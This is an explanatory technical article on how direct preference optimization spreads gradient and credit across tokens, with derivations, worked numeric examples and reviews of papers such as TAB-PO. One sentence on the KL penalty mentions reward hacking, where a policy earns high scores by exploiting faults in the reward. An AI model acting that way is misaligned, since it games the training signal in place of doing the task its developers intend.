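# How direct preference optimization distributes gradient and credit across tokens

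## Preference pairs, the DPO loss and the credit assignment problem

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a method for fine-tuning a language model on judgements about which of two answers is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then the standard way to train chat models on such judgements. Each training example has a prompt, two complete answers, and a label marking the better answer. The model produces text in small pieces called tokens, so training converts a single judgement about whole answers into many small changes to token probabilities. Researchers disagree about how well this conversion works and whether changing it produces better models.

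### Tokens and response probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) gives a typical vocabulary size of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. At each position, the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens already written. A program draws one token from these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until the response ends.

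The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm of that probability is a sum:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $y_t$ the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it, and $\pi$ the model. If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, its probability is 0.1. The natural logarithms of the token probabilities are −0.69, −0.22 and −1.39, which add up to −2.30, the logarithm of 0.1. This identity later allows a loss on responses to be written as a loss on tokens.

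### From rewards to a loss on pairs

A preference pair holds a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the letters stand for "win" and "lose"). To learn from such pairs, RLHF and DPO both rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assigns each response a numerical reward $r$ and makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference:

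$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of two points gives 0.88. Adding the same constant to both rewards does not change the probability, and the derivation of DPO depends on this.

RLHF uses the model in two stages. Developers first fit a separate reward model to the preference pairs. They then train the language model, which the field calls the policy, to produce responses with high reward. The objective for the second stage is

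$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage, usually produced by supervised fine-tuning on example answers. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over responses that the policy generates. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy moves away from the reference. Roitman describes the penalty as an anchor against reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores by exploiting faults in the reward.

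This procedure requires a lot of memory and computation. It holds four models in memory at once (the policy, the reference model, the reward model, and a value model that predicts future reward) (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*), and it generates new responses at every training step. DPO does not need the reward model, the value model, or the generation of responses during training.

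It does so because the RLHF objective has an exact solution. For one prompt, the objective is the sum over all responses of $\pi(y \mid x)\,[\,r(x,y) - \beta \log (\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x))\,]$. Define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

and the same sum becomes $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the second can never be negative, and it reaches zero only at $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best possible policy. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

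$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it runs over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, and both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. It therefore drops out of the reward difference in the Bradley-Terry model. What remains contains only probabilities that the two language models can supply. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ and taking the negative logarithm of the preference probability yields the DPO loss for one pair:

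$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Training minimizes the average of this loss over the dataset.

To check the algebra, suppose only two responses exist, the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, their rewards are 1 and 0, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The formula for $\pi^*$ gives probabilities of 0.881 and 0.119. Dividing each by 0.5 and taking the natural logarithm gives 0.566 and −1.434, which differ by 2.0. Multiplying that difference by $\beta$ gives 1.0, the original difference in reward.

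The DPO loss has no explicit KL term. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the constraint enters implicitly, through the reference model in the denominators. DPO's equivalence with RLHF holds at the optimum, and it assumes that the Bradley-Terry model describes the labels, that the data are rich enough to determine the rewards, and that training reaches the best policy. A finite dataset directly constrains the policy only on the responses it contains.

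### The same loss, token by token

Because the logarithm of a response's probability is a sum over tokens, so is each term inside the DPO loss. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, write the loss token by token, which is equivalent to

$$L = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\Big[\sum_{t \in y_w} a_t - \sum_{t \in y_l} a_t\Big]$$

Only the notation has changed. Here $a_t$ is the log-ratio of the token at position $t$, which is the policy's log-probability for the token minus the reference model's. It is positive if training has made the token more likely in its context and negative if less likely. The log-ratio multiplied by $\beta$ is the implicit token reward. The margin $m$ is the total of these rewards in the chosen response minus the total in the rejected one. Every token of both responses contributes one term, and the prompt contributes none. The sums are not divided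 by length, so a longer response has more terms.

At the start of training, the policy is identical to the reference model, so every log-ratio is zero, the margin is zero, and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.693. The loss falls as the margin grows, to 0.313 at a margin of 1 and 0.127 at a margin of 2.

The parameter $\beta$ sets how strongly the RLHF objective penalizes departures from the reference model, and it converts log-ratios into units of reward in the DPO loss. *Direct Preference Optimization* used a default of 0.1, and 0.5 for summarizing Reddit posts. To reach a margin of 2, the two responses' total log-ratios must differ by 4 when $\beta$ is 0.5, but by 20 when $\beta$ is 0.1. A smaller $\beta$ therefore lets the policy move much further from the reference model before the loss levels off. In the toy case above, cutting $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the best policy's probability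 for the better response from 0.881 to more than 0.9999.

A total difference of 20 can come from small changes at each token. If both responses have 100 tokens, the difference reaches 20 when every log-ratio rises by 0.1 in the chosen response and falls by 0.1 in the rejected one. Each token in the chosen response then becomes about 11% more likely than before, and each token in the rejected response about 10% less likely.

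### One label, many tokens

Suppose the prompt asks how long a marathon is. The chosen response is "It is 42 kilometres" and the rejected response is "A marathon is 52 kilometres long". A reader who knows the distance can see that the second response was rejected because of "52", its only error. But the dataset contains only the prompt, the two responses and a label showing which was preferred, and the label applies to "A", "marathon" and "long" as much as to "52". The data would be the same if the annotator had disliked the longer wording.

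The credit assignment problem is to work out which parts of a sequence were responsible for a judgement on the whole. The DPO loss does not solve this problem within a pair, because the loss depends on the token terms only through their sum. The table shows log-ratios for the rejected response under two imaginary policies, with each word treated as one token.

| Policy | A | marathon | is | 52 | kilometres | long | Sum |
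|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 0 | 0 | 0 | −6 | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| Spread | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −6 |

Suppose both policies have log-ratios of +1 on each of the four chosen tokens, for a sum of +4. With $\beta$ at 0.1, both have a margin of 0.1 × (4 + 6) = 1.0 and a loss of 0.313, so DPO rates them equally on this pair. The first policy has become much less likely to say that a marathon is 52 kilometres and is otherwise unchanged on this sentence. The second has become less likely to write each word of it, including the correct ones.

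Supervised fine-tuning does not face the credit assignment problem in this form, because an example answer supplies a target at every position, while a preference label supplies only one comparison for the entire pair. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) contrasts instruction tuning, which updates the model token by token, with RLHF, which works at the level of the response.

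In conventional RLHF, a value model helps with the credit assignment problem. The reward model usually gives its score only at the final token. Wang and colleagues call this an outcome reward, as opposed to a process reward, which scores intermediate steps. The value model estimates, at each position, how much reward is still to come, and a token that raises the estimate receives credit. DPO, as originally derived, has no such estimate. Rafailov and colleagues describe the derivation as a contextual bandit, a decision problem with one choice and one payoff, where the choice is the whole response.

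DPO may still assign credit correctly, because a dataset contains thousands of pairs and patterns across them carry information that one pair lacks. Wrong distances should appear mostly in rejected responses, while "kilometres" should appear about equally often in chosen and rejected ones. A model that shares its parameters across these contexts could in principle end up close to the concentrated policy. Whether it does is an empirical question, and the answer depends on the data. If annotators consistently prefer short answers, for instance, the same process will attach credit to whatever makes answers short.

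### Three questions that need separate answers

Much of the argument about tokens in DPO conflates three questions. One is how training distributes the gradient across tokens, and how much each token's probability changes, when an optimizer lowers the loss on a pair. The loss formula and the structure of the network determine the answer, whatever the annotator's reasons for the preference.

Rafailov and colleagues showed that one can read a DPO-trained model as a token-level Q-function, which gives the expected future reward after each token. This justifies treating the log-ratios as token rewards, but these rewards may not be large on the tokens that decided the preference. They also say that how well the rewards match the true reward depends on the training data.

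Another question, a practical one, is whether it helps to weight tokens unequally in the loss or leave some out. Many DPO variants do this, on the theory that "52" should get more weight than "long".

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Even if DPO treats tokens equally within each pair, training on many pairs can produce uneven token rewards. A variant that weights tokens can outperform plain DPO without identifying the tokens responsible for the preference, because the weights also change the overall size of the updates and the influence of long responses.

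### How the chat benchmarks work

Evidence on the practical question often comes from three benchmarks for chat models, all of which use another language model as the judge.

- **AlpacaEval 2** has 805 instructions; GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answers with answers that GPT-4 Turbo wrote, and the score is a win rate, as Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, explain.
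- **Arena-Hard** has 500 difficult prompts, which Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, selected from a public site where users vote on anonymous models; a judge model compares each answer with a baseline model's.
- **MT-Bench** has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories such as writing, math and coding, with GPT-4 as the judge; it comes from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*.

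Model judges are cheap and reasonably faithful to human judgments. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. They also found that GPT-4 kept its verdict only 65% of the time when the order of two very similar answers was swapped.

Length is the more serious bias for work on DPO, because a training method can easily make answers longer. When Dubois and colleagues told one version of GPT-4 Turbo to be detailed instead of concise, its AlpacaEval win rate rose from 22.9% to 64.3%. Their length-controlled win rate uses a regression to estimate what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been equally long. With this correction, the win rate rose only from 41.9% to 51.6%.

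The benchmarks also differ in how well they distinguish between models. Li and colleagues compared 20 leading models and found that confidence intervals did not overlap for 87.4% of model pairs on Arena-Hard and 83.2% on length-controlled AlpacaEval, but only 22.6% on MT-Bench. A gap of a tenth of a point on MT-Bench between two DPO variants of the same model is therefore very weak evidence that the higher-scoring one is better.

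## How one loss reaches each token: equal coefficients, unequal gradients

An optimizer lowers the loss by changing the model's parameters in small steps. It uses the gradient, the list of the loss's slopes with respect to every parameter, to set the direction of each step. In DPO, the gradient for one pair is a sum with one term per token. All the terms have the same coefficient, but their sizes can differ by a factor of a thousand, and some of them cancel.

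### The same coefficient on every token

The loss for one pair is $L = -\log \sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the margin. The derivative of $\sigma(m)$ is $\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)$, so the slope of the loss with respect to the margin is

$$\frac{dL}{dm} = -\frac{\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)}{\sigma(m)} = -\sigma(-m)$$

The number $\sigma(-m)$ is the pair factor. The margin in turn depends on the parameters $\theta$ only through the policy's log-probabilities, because the reference model is frozen and its terms have no slope. Multiplying the two slopes gives

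$$\nabla_\theta L = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left[\sum_{t \in y_w} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t}) - \sum_{t \in y_l} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})\right]$$

*Direct Preference Optimization* derived this gradient for whole responses. Gradient descent pushes up the log-probability of every chosen token and pushes down that of every rejected token. The coefficient is $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ for every token, regardless of the token's identity, its position, or how far its probability has already moved.

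The coefficient does differ between pairs, and it changes during training:

| Margin | Pair factor | Coefficient with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.088 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.012 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.002 |

A pair the policy ranks badly has far more influence than one it already ranks well. Within a pair, every token has the same coefficient. But Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* that equal coefficients do not produce equal gradients, because each token's own gradient depends on its context and on the network.

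### Confident tokens contribute almost nothing

The last layer of a language model produces one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}, \qquad \log p_y = z_y - \log \sum_u e^{z_u}$$

Differentiating the second expression gives the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the logits. The derivative is $1 - p_y$ for the token $y$ that occurs and $-p_v$ for any other token $v$, so the gradient is a one-hot vector (1 for the token that occurs, 0 everywhere else) minus the predicted distribution. Multiplying it by the coefficient above gives the exact DPO gradient at the logits. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) writes out this gradient for chosen tokens.

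Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the first one occurs in the response, the gradient is (0.3, −0.2, −0.1). If the second occurs, it is (−0.7, 0.8, −0.1). The L1 norm, the sum of the entries' absolute values, is 0.6 in the first case and 1.6 in the second. In general, the entry for the token that occurs is $1-p$, where $p$ is the token confidence, and the absolute values of the other entries also add up to $1-p$. The L1 norm is therefore $2(1-p)$. It is 0.002 at confidence 0.999, 0.2 at 0.9, 1.0 at 0.5, and 1.9 at 0.05.

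*GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) represents a chosen response by a single gradient direction. An ordinary sum of the token gradients would mainly reflect the few tokens to which the model gave low probability, so the method divides each token's gradient by $2(1-p)$ before adding.

The rule is exact for logit gradients but only approximate for parameter gradients. The parameter gradient is the logit gradient multiplied by a matrix of each logit's sensitivity to each parameter, and this matrix varies with context. Two tokens predicted with the same confidence can therefore have parameter gradients of different sizes. Common optimizers such as Adam also rescale the gradient for each parameter, so the relative sizes of the tokens' gradients matter more than their absolute sizes.

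Some papers describe a stronger effect of low confidence. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026), analyzing a related loss, writes each token's gradient as $\nabla p / p$ and concludes that it is inversely proportional to the token's probability, so that a token ten million times less likely than the others would dominate. But $\nabla p$ also shrinks as $p$ does. At the logits, the slope of $p$ is $p(1-p)$, and dividing by $p$ leaves $1-p$. The logit gradient of an extremely unlikely token has an L1 norm close to 2, about twice that of a token with confidence 0.5. It does dominate the gradients of tokens the model is nearly sure of, because those are close to zero.

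### The push on chosen tokens fades and the push on rejected tokens grows

The same formula applies to chosen and rejected tokens, but training moves their probabilities in opposite directions. A chosen token's gradient shrinks with $1-p$ as the token becomes more likely. For a rejected token, $1-p$ grows as the token becomes less likely, so each update that lowers its probability makes the next gradient larger. Only the pair factor counteracts this growth.

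When $\beta$ is 0.1, the pair factor takes effect slowly. At the start of training, when the pair factor is 0.5, a token with confidence 0.5 has a gradient with an L1 norm of 0.05, including the coefficient. The table shows what happens if only this token's probability changes.

| Token | Confidence | Pair factor | L1 norm of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either, at the start | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.050 |
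| Chosen, after training | 0.995 | 0.483 | 0.0005 |
| Rejected, after training | 0.005 | 0.387 | 0.077 |

The push on the chosen token has fallen to about a hundredth of its original size. The push on the rejected token has grown by half, even though that token is now a hundred times less likely. That push would fall below its starting size only if the token's probability dropped below one in 100,000. In a real pair, many other tokens add to the margin, so the pair factor shrinks sooner.

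An early paper, *3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2024), made this asymmetry look more extreme. Yan and colleagues differentiated the loss with respect to the probabilities of the two responses. The ratio of the rejected slope to the chosen slope is $-\pi(y_w)/\pi(y_l)$. As the rejected response's probability approaches zero, its slope goes to infinity (for $\beta$ below 1) and the chosen response's slope goes to zero. They concluded that DPO gradually stops improving chosen responses and only suppresses rejected ones. They illustrated this with a small network that chose among ten responses to each of four prompts. The slope for rejected responses rose sharply as their probability approached zero, and the probability of the chosen responses rose and then fell.

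*Rethinking DPO* (2025) has the same expression, with the rejected response's probability in the denominator. *InfoPO* (2025) infers from it that the parameter update itself becomes extremely large. That does not follow, because an optimizer changes probabilities only indirectly, through parameters that change the logits. For a rejected token with $\beta$ at 0.1 and the pair factor held at 0.5, the slope with respect to the probability is 0.05/0.5, or 0.1, at a probability of 0.5. At a probability of 0.001 it is 50, which is 500 times as steep. But a small change in the token's logit moves its probability by $p(1-p)$ times as much, which is 0.25 in the first case and about 0.001 in the second. The slopes with respect to the logit are therefore 0.025 and about 0.05, which differ by only a factor of two.

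Yan and colleagues reached the same result in an appendix, where they extended the derivation to the logits of single tokens and found that the gradients of chosen and rejected tokens are on the same scale. They took this as a sign that DPO may not be numerically unstable for a single token, but they still expected the response-level effects to matter when a model generates text token by token. One of their remedies, Flex-DPO, uses a smaller $\beta$ for the rejected response than for the chosen one, so the two responses have different coefficients, but all tokens within a response still share the same one. In a poem-writing test with the chosen response's $\beta$ fixed at 0.1, lowering the rejected response's $\beta$ below about 0.08 did not consistently help.

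### Shared openings cancel

The two responses in a pair often begin with the same words. At each position before they diverge, both have the same token in the same context, so the policy gives that token the same probability and the same gradient in both. The two gradients enter the loss gradient with opposite signs, so they cancel exactly for every parameter in the network. In *TAB-PO*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) note a drawback of this cancellation. If the model is unsure of a correct token in the shared opening, DPO gives it no direct signal to become more confident.

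At the first diverging token, the context is still the same, so the predicted distribution $p$ is the same too. The two one-hot vectors differ. Writing $e_c$ for the one-hot vector of the chosen response's token and $e_r$ for that of the rejected response's, the bracket in the DPO gradient becomes

$$(e_c - p) - (e_r - p) = e_c - e_r$$

The distribution cancels, leaving a vector with +1 on the chosen candidate, −1 on the rejected candidate and 0 on the rest of the vocabulary, whatever the candidates' probabilities. Its L1 norm is always 2. In *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (2024), the formula for the first DPO update contains a similar difference between chosen and rejected output vectors, multiplied by $\beta/2$.

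The pushes on the two logits are equal in size here, but the log-probabilities can change by different amounts. If the optimizer raises the chosen token's logit by a small amount $\varepsilon$ and lowers the rejected token's by the same amount, the chosen token's log-probability rises by $\varepsilon(1 - p_c + p_r)$ and the rejected token's falls by $\varepsilon(1 + p_c - p_r)$. With $p_c = 0.6$ and $p_r = 0.3$, the rise is $0.7\varepsilon$ and the fall is $1.3\varepsilon$. If the two probabilities are swapped, the rise is $1.3\varepsilon$ and the fall is $0.7\varepsilon$. In both cases, the gap between the log-probabilities widens by $2\varepsilon$. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) likewise found, in a simplified model whose next-token distributions can be adjusted separately, no change before the first diverging token and a rise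 for the chosen token at that point.

After that point, even identical tokens have different contexts. A full stop after "12" and a full stop after "13" may have different probabilities, and even if they don't, the network's internal state differs, so their gradients do not cancel exactly. The more similarly the two contexts affect the network, the more the gradients cancel. This similarity also determines how much one token's update affects other tokens through the shared parameters.

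### "12" against "13"

Suppose a prompt asks for a sum. The chosen response is "The total is 12." and the rejected response is "The total is 13.", with each number a single token. Training has just begun and $\beta$ is 0.1, so the coefficient is 0.05.

| Token | Confidence | L1 norm at the logits |
|---|---|---|
| "The", "total", "is" | any | 0 |
| "12" against "13" | any | 0.1 |
| Final full stop, in either response | 0.98 | 0.002 |
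| Irrelevant later word | 0.05 | 0.095 |

In the last row, we suppose that one response continues with a remark unrelated to the sum, and that the model gives one word of the remark a low probability. The gradient at the full stop is a fiftieth as large as the gradient at the number, which seems reasonable, but the gradient at the irrelevant word is 95% as large. This is because the formula $2(1-p)$ depends only on the token's probability, not on its relevance to the sum.

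The pair was also convenient because its responses diverged exactly where the answer was wrong. In the earlier pair about the marathon, "It is 42 kilometres" and "A marathon is 52 kilometres long" diverge at "It" and "A". Those words receive the full push of 0.1, although they affect only the wording. If the model gives the incorrect "52" a confidence of 0.9, the push against it is 0.01. If "long" has a confidence of 0.3, the push against it is 0.07, seven times as large. DPO is therefore especially slow to start correcting a confident mistake, unless the mistake falls on the first diverging token.

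Patterns across many pairs can offset some of this, but the size of a token's gradient in one pair is poor evidence that the token mattered to the annotator. This is a reason for caution when a paper such as *ConfPO* (2025) finds that a few low-confidence tokens have most of the gradient and treats those tokens as the critical ones.

### Gradient dilution in structured outputs

The mismatch between gradient and relevance could do the most harm where only a few tokens matter. Fodeh and colleagues studied models that extract information from text and write it as JSON, a format full of brackets, quotation marks and repeated field names. In one task, SciERC, the model finds entities and the relations between them in scientific text. In the other, PV-Miner, it labels messages between patients and clinicians. The chosen response is the correct record, and the rejected response is a valid record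 with a plausible error, such as a wrong label, a missing or invented entry, or a wrong link between entries. Experts supplied 40% of the pairs, and the rest are patterned on mistakes that the model made on validation data.

In such outputs, only 20.0% of tokens on PV-Miner and 13.4% on SciERC directly determine the score. Fodeh and colleagues argue that much of DPO's update therefore goes to brackets and field names after the first diverging token, which they call gradient dilution. They also describe token erosion, in which a correct token in the chosen response becomes less likely while the margin between the responses grows. If a correct label's log-probability falls by 0.5 and the wrong label's falls by 3, the difference between the responses still grows by 2.5, which lowers the DPO loss.

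The dilution argument is based on the number of tokens, not the size of their gradients. Brackets and field names are usually easy to predict after supervised fine-tuning, so their gradients tend to be small. Suppose an output has 1,000 tokens, of which 134 are critical and have a confidence of 0.9 each. If the other 866 have a confidence of 0.999, they account for only 6% of the summed L1 norms, before any cancellation. If their confidence is 0.99, they account for 39%. Dilution can therefore be negligible or serious, depending on how well the model has already learned the format. Fodeh and colleagues also charted where the gradient went during training, and found a visible share on formatting tokens under DPO and several of its variants.

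Their remedy, TAB-PO, leaves the DPO term as it is and adds a second one, which they call a barrier:

$$L_{\text{TAB-PO}} = L_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\,\frac{\sum_t g_t\,\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t})\big]}{\max\big(1, \sum_t g_t\big)}$$

The switch $g_t$ is 1 if the policy's confidence in a chosen token is below a threshold $\tau$, and 0 otherwise. The barrier is ordinary supervised training on the chosen tokens the model is least sure of. In the standard setting for the ablations, $\tau$ is 0.87, $\lambda$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.5. If ten tokens fall below the threshold, the barrier gives each a coefficient of 0.05. The DPO coefficient starts at 0.25 and falls to 0.009 at a margin of 4, but the barrier's coefficient does not depend on the margin. The barrier applies only to the chosen response, so its gradient does not cancel over an opening that both responses share.

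The barrier selects tokens by the model's confidence in them, so it too depends on how surprising each token is. In JSON, surprise is a fair substitute for relevance because most of the format is predictable. Fodeh and colleagues found that the barrier was most active on the critical tokens. Surprise would be a weaker guide in free text, where the model has low confidence in any unusual word.

Across six Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, TAB-PO raised the F1 score for relations on SciERC by an average of 7.9 points over supervised fine-tuning, while plain DPO raised it by about 0.6 points. F1 combines the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of correct items that the model found, on a scale up to 100. TAB-PO also beat the best of six DPO-style competitors in 39 of 42 comparisons, with each result averaged over three training runs.

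These gains do not show that dilution was the problem, because TAB-PO also adds further supervised training on correct answers. The ablations vary the barrier's threshold and weight, but none uses the barrier without the preference term, which would show how much of the gain comes from the extra supervision alone. Giving critical tokens larger weights tests dilution more directly, and it had smaller effects. When Fodeh and colleagues added these weights to TAB-PO, the F1 score for detailed labels on PV-Miner rose from 78.1 to 79.6, and the score for relations on SciERC rose from 46.7 to 47.1.

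Lowering the threshold $\tau$ to 0.25 reduced PV-Miner scores by an average of 18.3 points. For top-level labels, the score fell to 61.6, compared with 74.8 for plain DPO on the same model. One possible reason is that the barrier averages over the tokens it selects, so when a low threshold selects fewer tokens, each receives a larger coefficient.

### Longer responses have more terms

Roitman stresses that DPO does not average over a response's tokens or mask any out. If the chosen response has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 100, the gradient has 300 terms that push token probabilities up and 100 that push them down, all with the same coefficient.

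Length also affects how quickly the margin grows. With $\beta$ at 0.1, raising the log-ratio of every token in the chosen response by 0.05 adds 1.5 to the margin if the response has 300 tokens, but only 0.5 if it has 100. Most of those tokens may be irrelevant to the preference, but once the margin is large, the pair factor shrinks for every token in the pair, including any that still need correcting.

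In the data of Fodeh and colleagues, outputs range from 35 to 1,140 tokens on PV-Miner and from 116 to 3,112 on SciERC, excluding empty records. The longest SciERC output has about 27 times as many terms as the shortest, but its gradient need not be 27 times as large, because terms that point in different directions partly offset each other. If the terms were equal in size and their directions unrelated, the total would grow with the square root of their number, or about fivefold. A shared opening also removes terms. If two 300-token responses first differ at position 290, each contributes only its last 11 positions.

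Some DPO variants, such as SimPO, which also drops the reference model, divide each response's sum by its length. The coefficient on each token is then $\beta$ times the pair factor, divided by the number of tokens in its response. With $\beta$ at 10, a typical scale for SimPO, and a pair factor of 0.5, the coefficient is 0.05 for each token of a 100-token response and about 0.017 for each token of a 300-token response. Coefficients are still equal within a response, but they differ between responses of different lengths. The gradients from a shared opening therefore cancel exactly only if the responses are equally long. If the chosen response is longer, its upward terms are smaller than the rejected response's downward terms, and the net effect is to push the probability of the shared words down.

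Fodeh and colleagues tested a similar normalization added to TAB-PO. The F1 score for locating the right passages rose from 85.3 to 86.4 on PV-Miner and from 85.0 to 85.6 on SciERC. The score for linking mentions of the same entity on SciERC fell from 35.1 to 34.8.

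## How updates to one token change others

Because a language model computes the probabilities of all tokens from the same parameters, a training step that makes one token more likely also changes the probabilities of many others. In DPO, these changes can make the chosen response less likely, even though the loss pushes up the probability of each of its tokens.

### The first-order rule

Take any token in any context, whether or not it occurs in the pair, and let $g$ be the gradient of its log-probability. Let $G$ be the pair's total gradient, which is the sum of the chosen tokens' gradients minus the sum of the rejected tokens' gradients. After one small step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$, the token's log-probability changes by

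$$\Delta \log \pi \approx \eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\langle g, G\rangle$$

The inner product $\langle g, G\rangle$ multiplies the matching entries of the two gradients and adds the results. In a model with two parameters, a token with gradient (1, 2) loses probability if the total gradient is (0.5, −1), because the inner product is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5. This can happen even to a chosen token. Its own gradient is one of the terms in $G$ and always raises its probability, but the other terms can lower it by more.

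Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, write the same rule as a product of three factors: the push at the logits, a measure of how similarly the network treats the two contexts, and a conversion from logits to log-probabilities. The second factor determines how far an update spreads. They tracked this spread using paraphrases that never appeared in training. During DPO, paraphrases of the chosen responses lost probability more slowly than paraphrases of the rejected ones, so the pushes reached similar text.

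The rule is accurate for small steps of plain gradient descent, but Adam's rescaling can change the size and even the sign of the inner product.

### Gradient entanglement

Adding up the rule over all the tokens in a response gives the change for the whole response. Let $a$ be the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability and $b$ that of the rejected response's, so that $G = a - b$. With $C = \eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, the changes are

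$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \approx C\big(\|a\|^2 - \langle a,b\rangle\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l) \approx C\big(\langle a,b\rangle - \|b\|^2\big)$$

Each response's change depends on the other response's gradient, a dependence Yuan and colleagues call gradient entanglement. Subtracting the rejected response's change from the chosen response's gives the change in the margin, $C\|a-b\|^2$, which is never negative. The margin therefore grows, but the formulas do not guarantee that the chosen response rises or that the rejected one falls. The table gives an example of each possible outcome.

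| Squared norm of $a$ | Squared norm of $b$ | Inner product | Chosen change ÷ $C$ | Rejected change ÷ $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 3 | +1 | −6 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 |

Both responses become less likely if the inner product lies between $\|a\|^2$ and a larger $\|b\|^2$, and both become more likely if it lies between $\|b\|^2$ and a larger $\|a\|^2$. The inner product cannot exceed $\|a\|\,\|b\|$, so the chosen response can become less likely only if the rejected response has the larger gradient. Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected response did have the larger gradient. Two effects from the previous section make this more likely. A rejected token's gradient grows as the token becomes less likely, and a longer rejected response contributes more terms.

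When Mistral 7B was trained with DPO to summarize Reddit posts, the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses tended to fall. The chosen log-probability rose with losses that add supervised training on the chosen response. Another proposal is to divide each response's gradient by its norm. The change in the chosen log-probability is then proportional to $\|a\|$ times one minus the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, where $a$ is the chosen response's gradient, so it cannot be negative.

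### Tokens after the responses diverge

Suppose each context had its own freely adjustable logits, with nothing shared between contexts. At the first position where the responses differ, the chosen token's log-probability would rise in proportion to the earlier factor $1 - p_c + p_r$, which is never negative. Each later chosen token has its own context, so only its own gradient would affect it, and that gradient pushes its probability up. Neither the chosen token at the first difference nor the chosen response as a whole could then lose probability, so the fall depends on sharing between contexts.

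Yuan and colleagues analyzed two responses that differ in one token and then continue with the same words. Their derivation treats the logits at the same position in the two responses as if they moved together. If $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the predicted distributions after the chosen and the rejected word, the change for a later token $y$ of the chosen response is proportional to

$$\langle e_y - p_w,\; p_l - p_w\rangle$$

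The shared token's log-probability falls in the chosen response if the model is more confident of that token after the chosen word than after the rejected one, and gives every alternative token less probability after the chosen word. Suppose a full stop has a probability of 0.9 after the chosen word "12" and 0.7 after the rejected word "13", and the two alternatives have probabilities of 0.06 and 0.04 after "12" and 0.2 and 0.1 after "13". The full stop's change is then −0.031 in the chosen response and −0.094 in the rejected one. The margin grows because the rejected response's value falls further. If the two sets of probabilities are swapped, both values rise.

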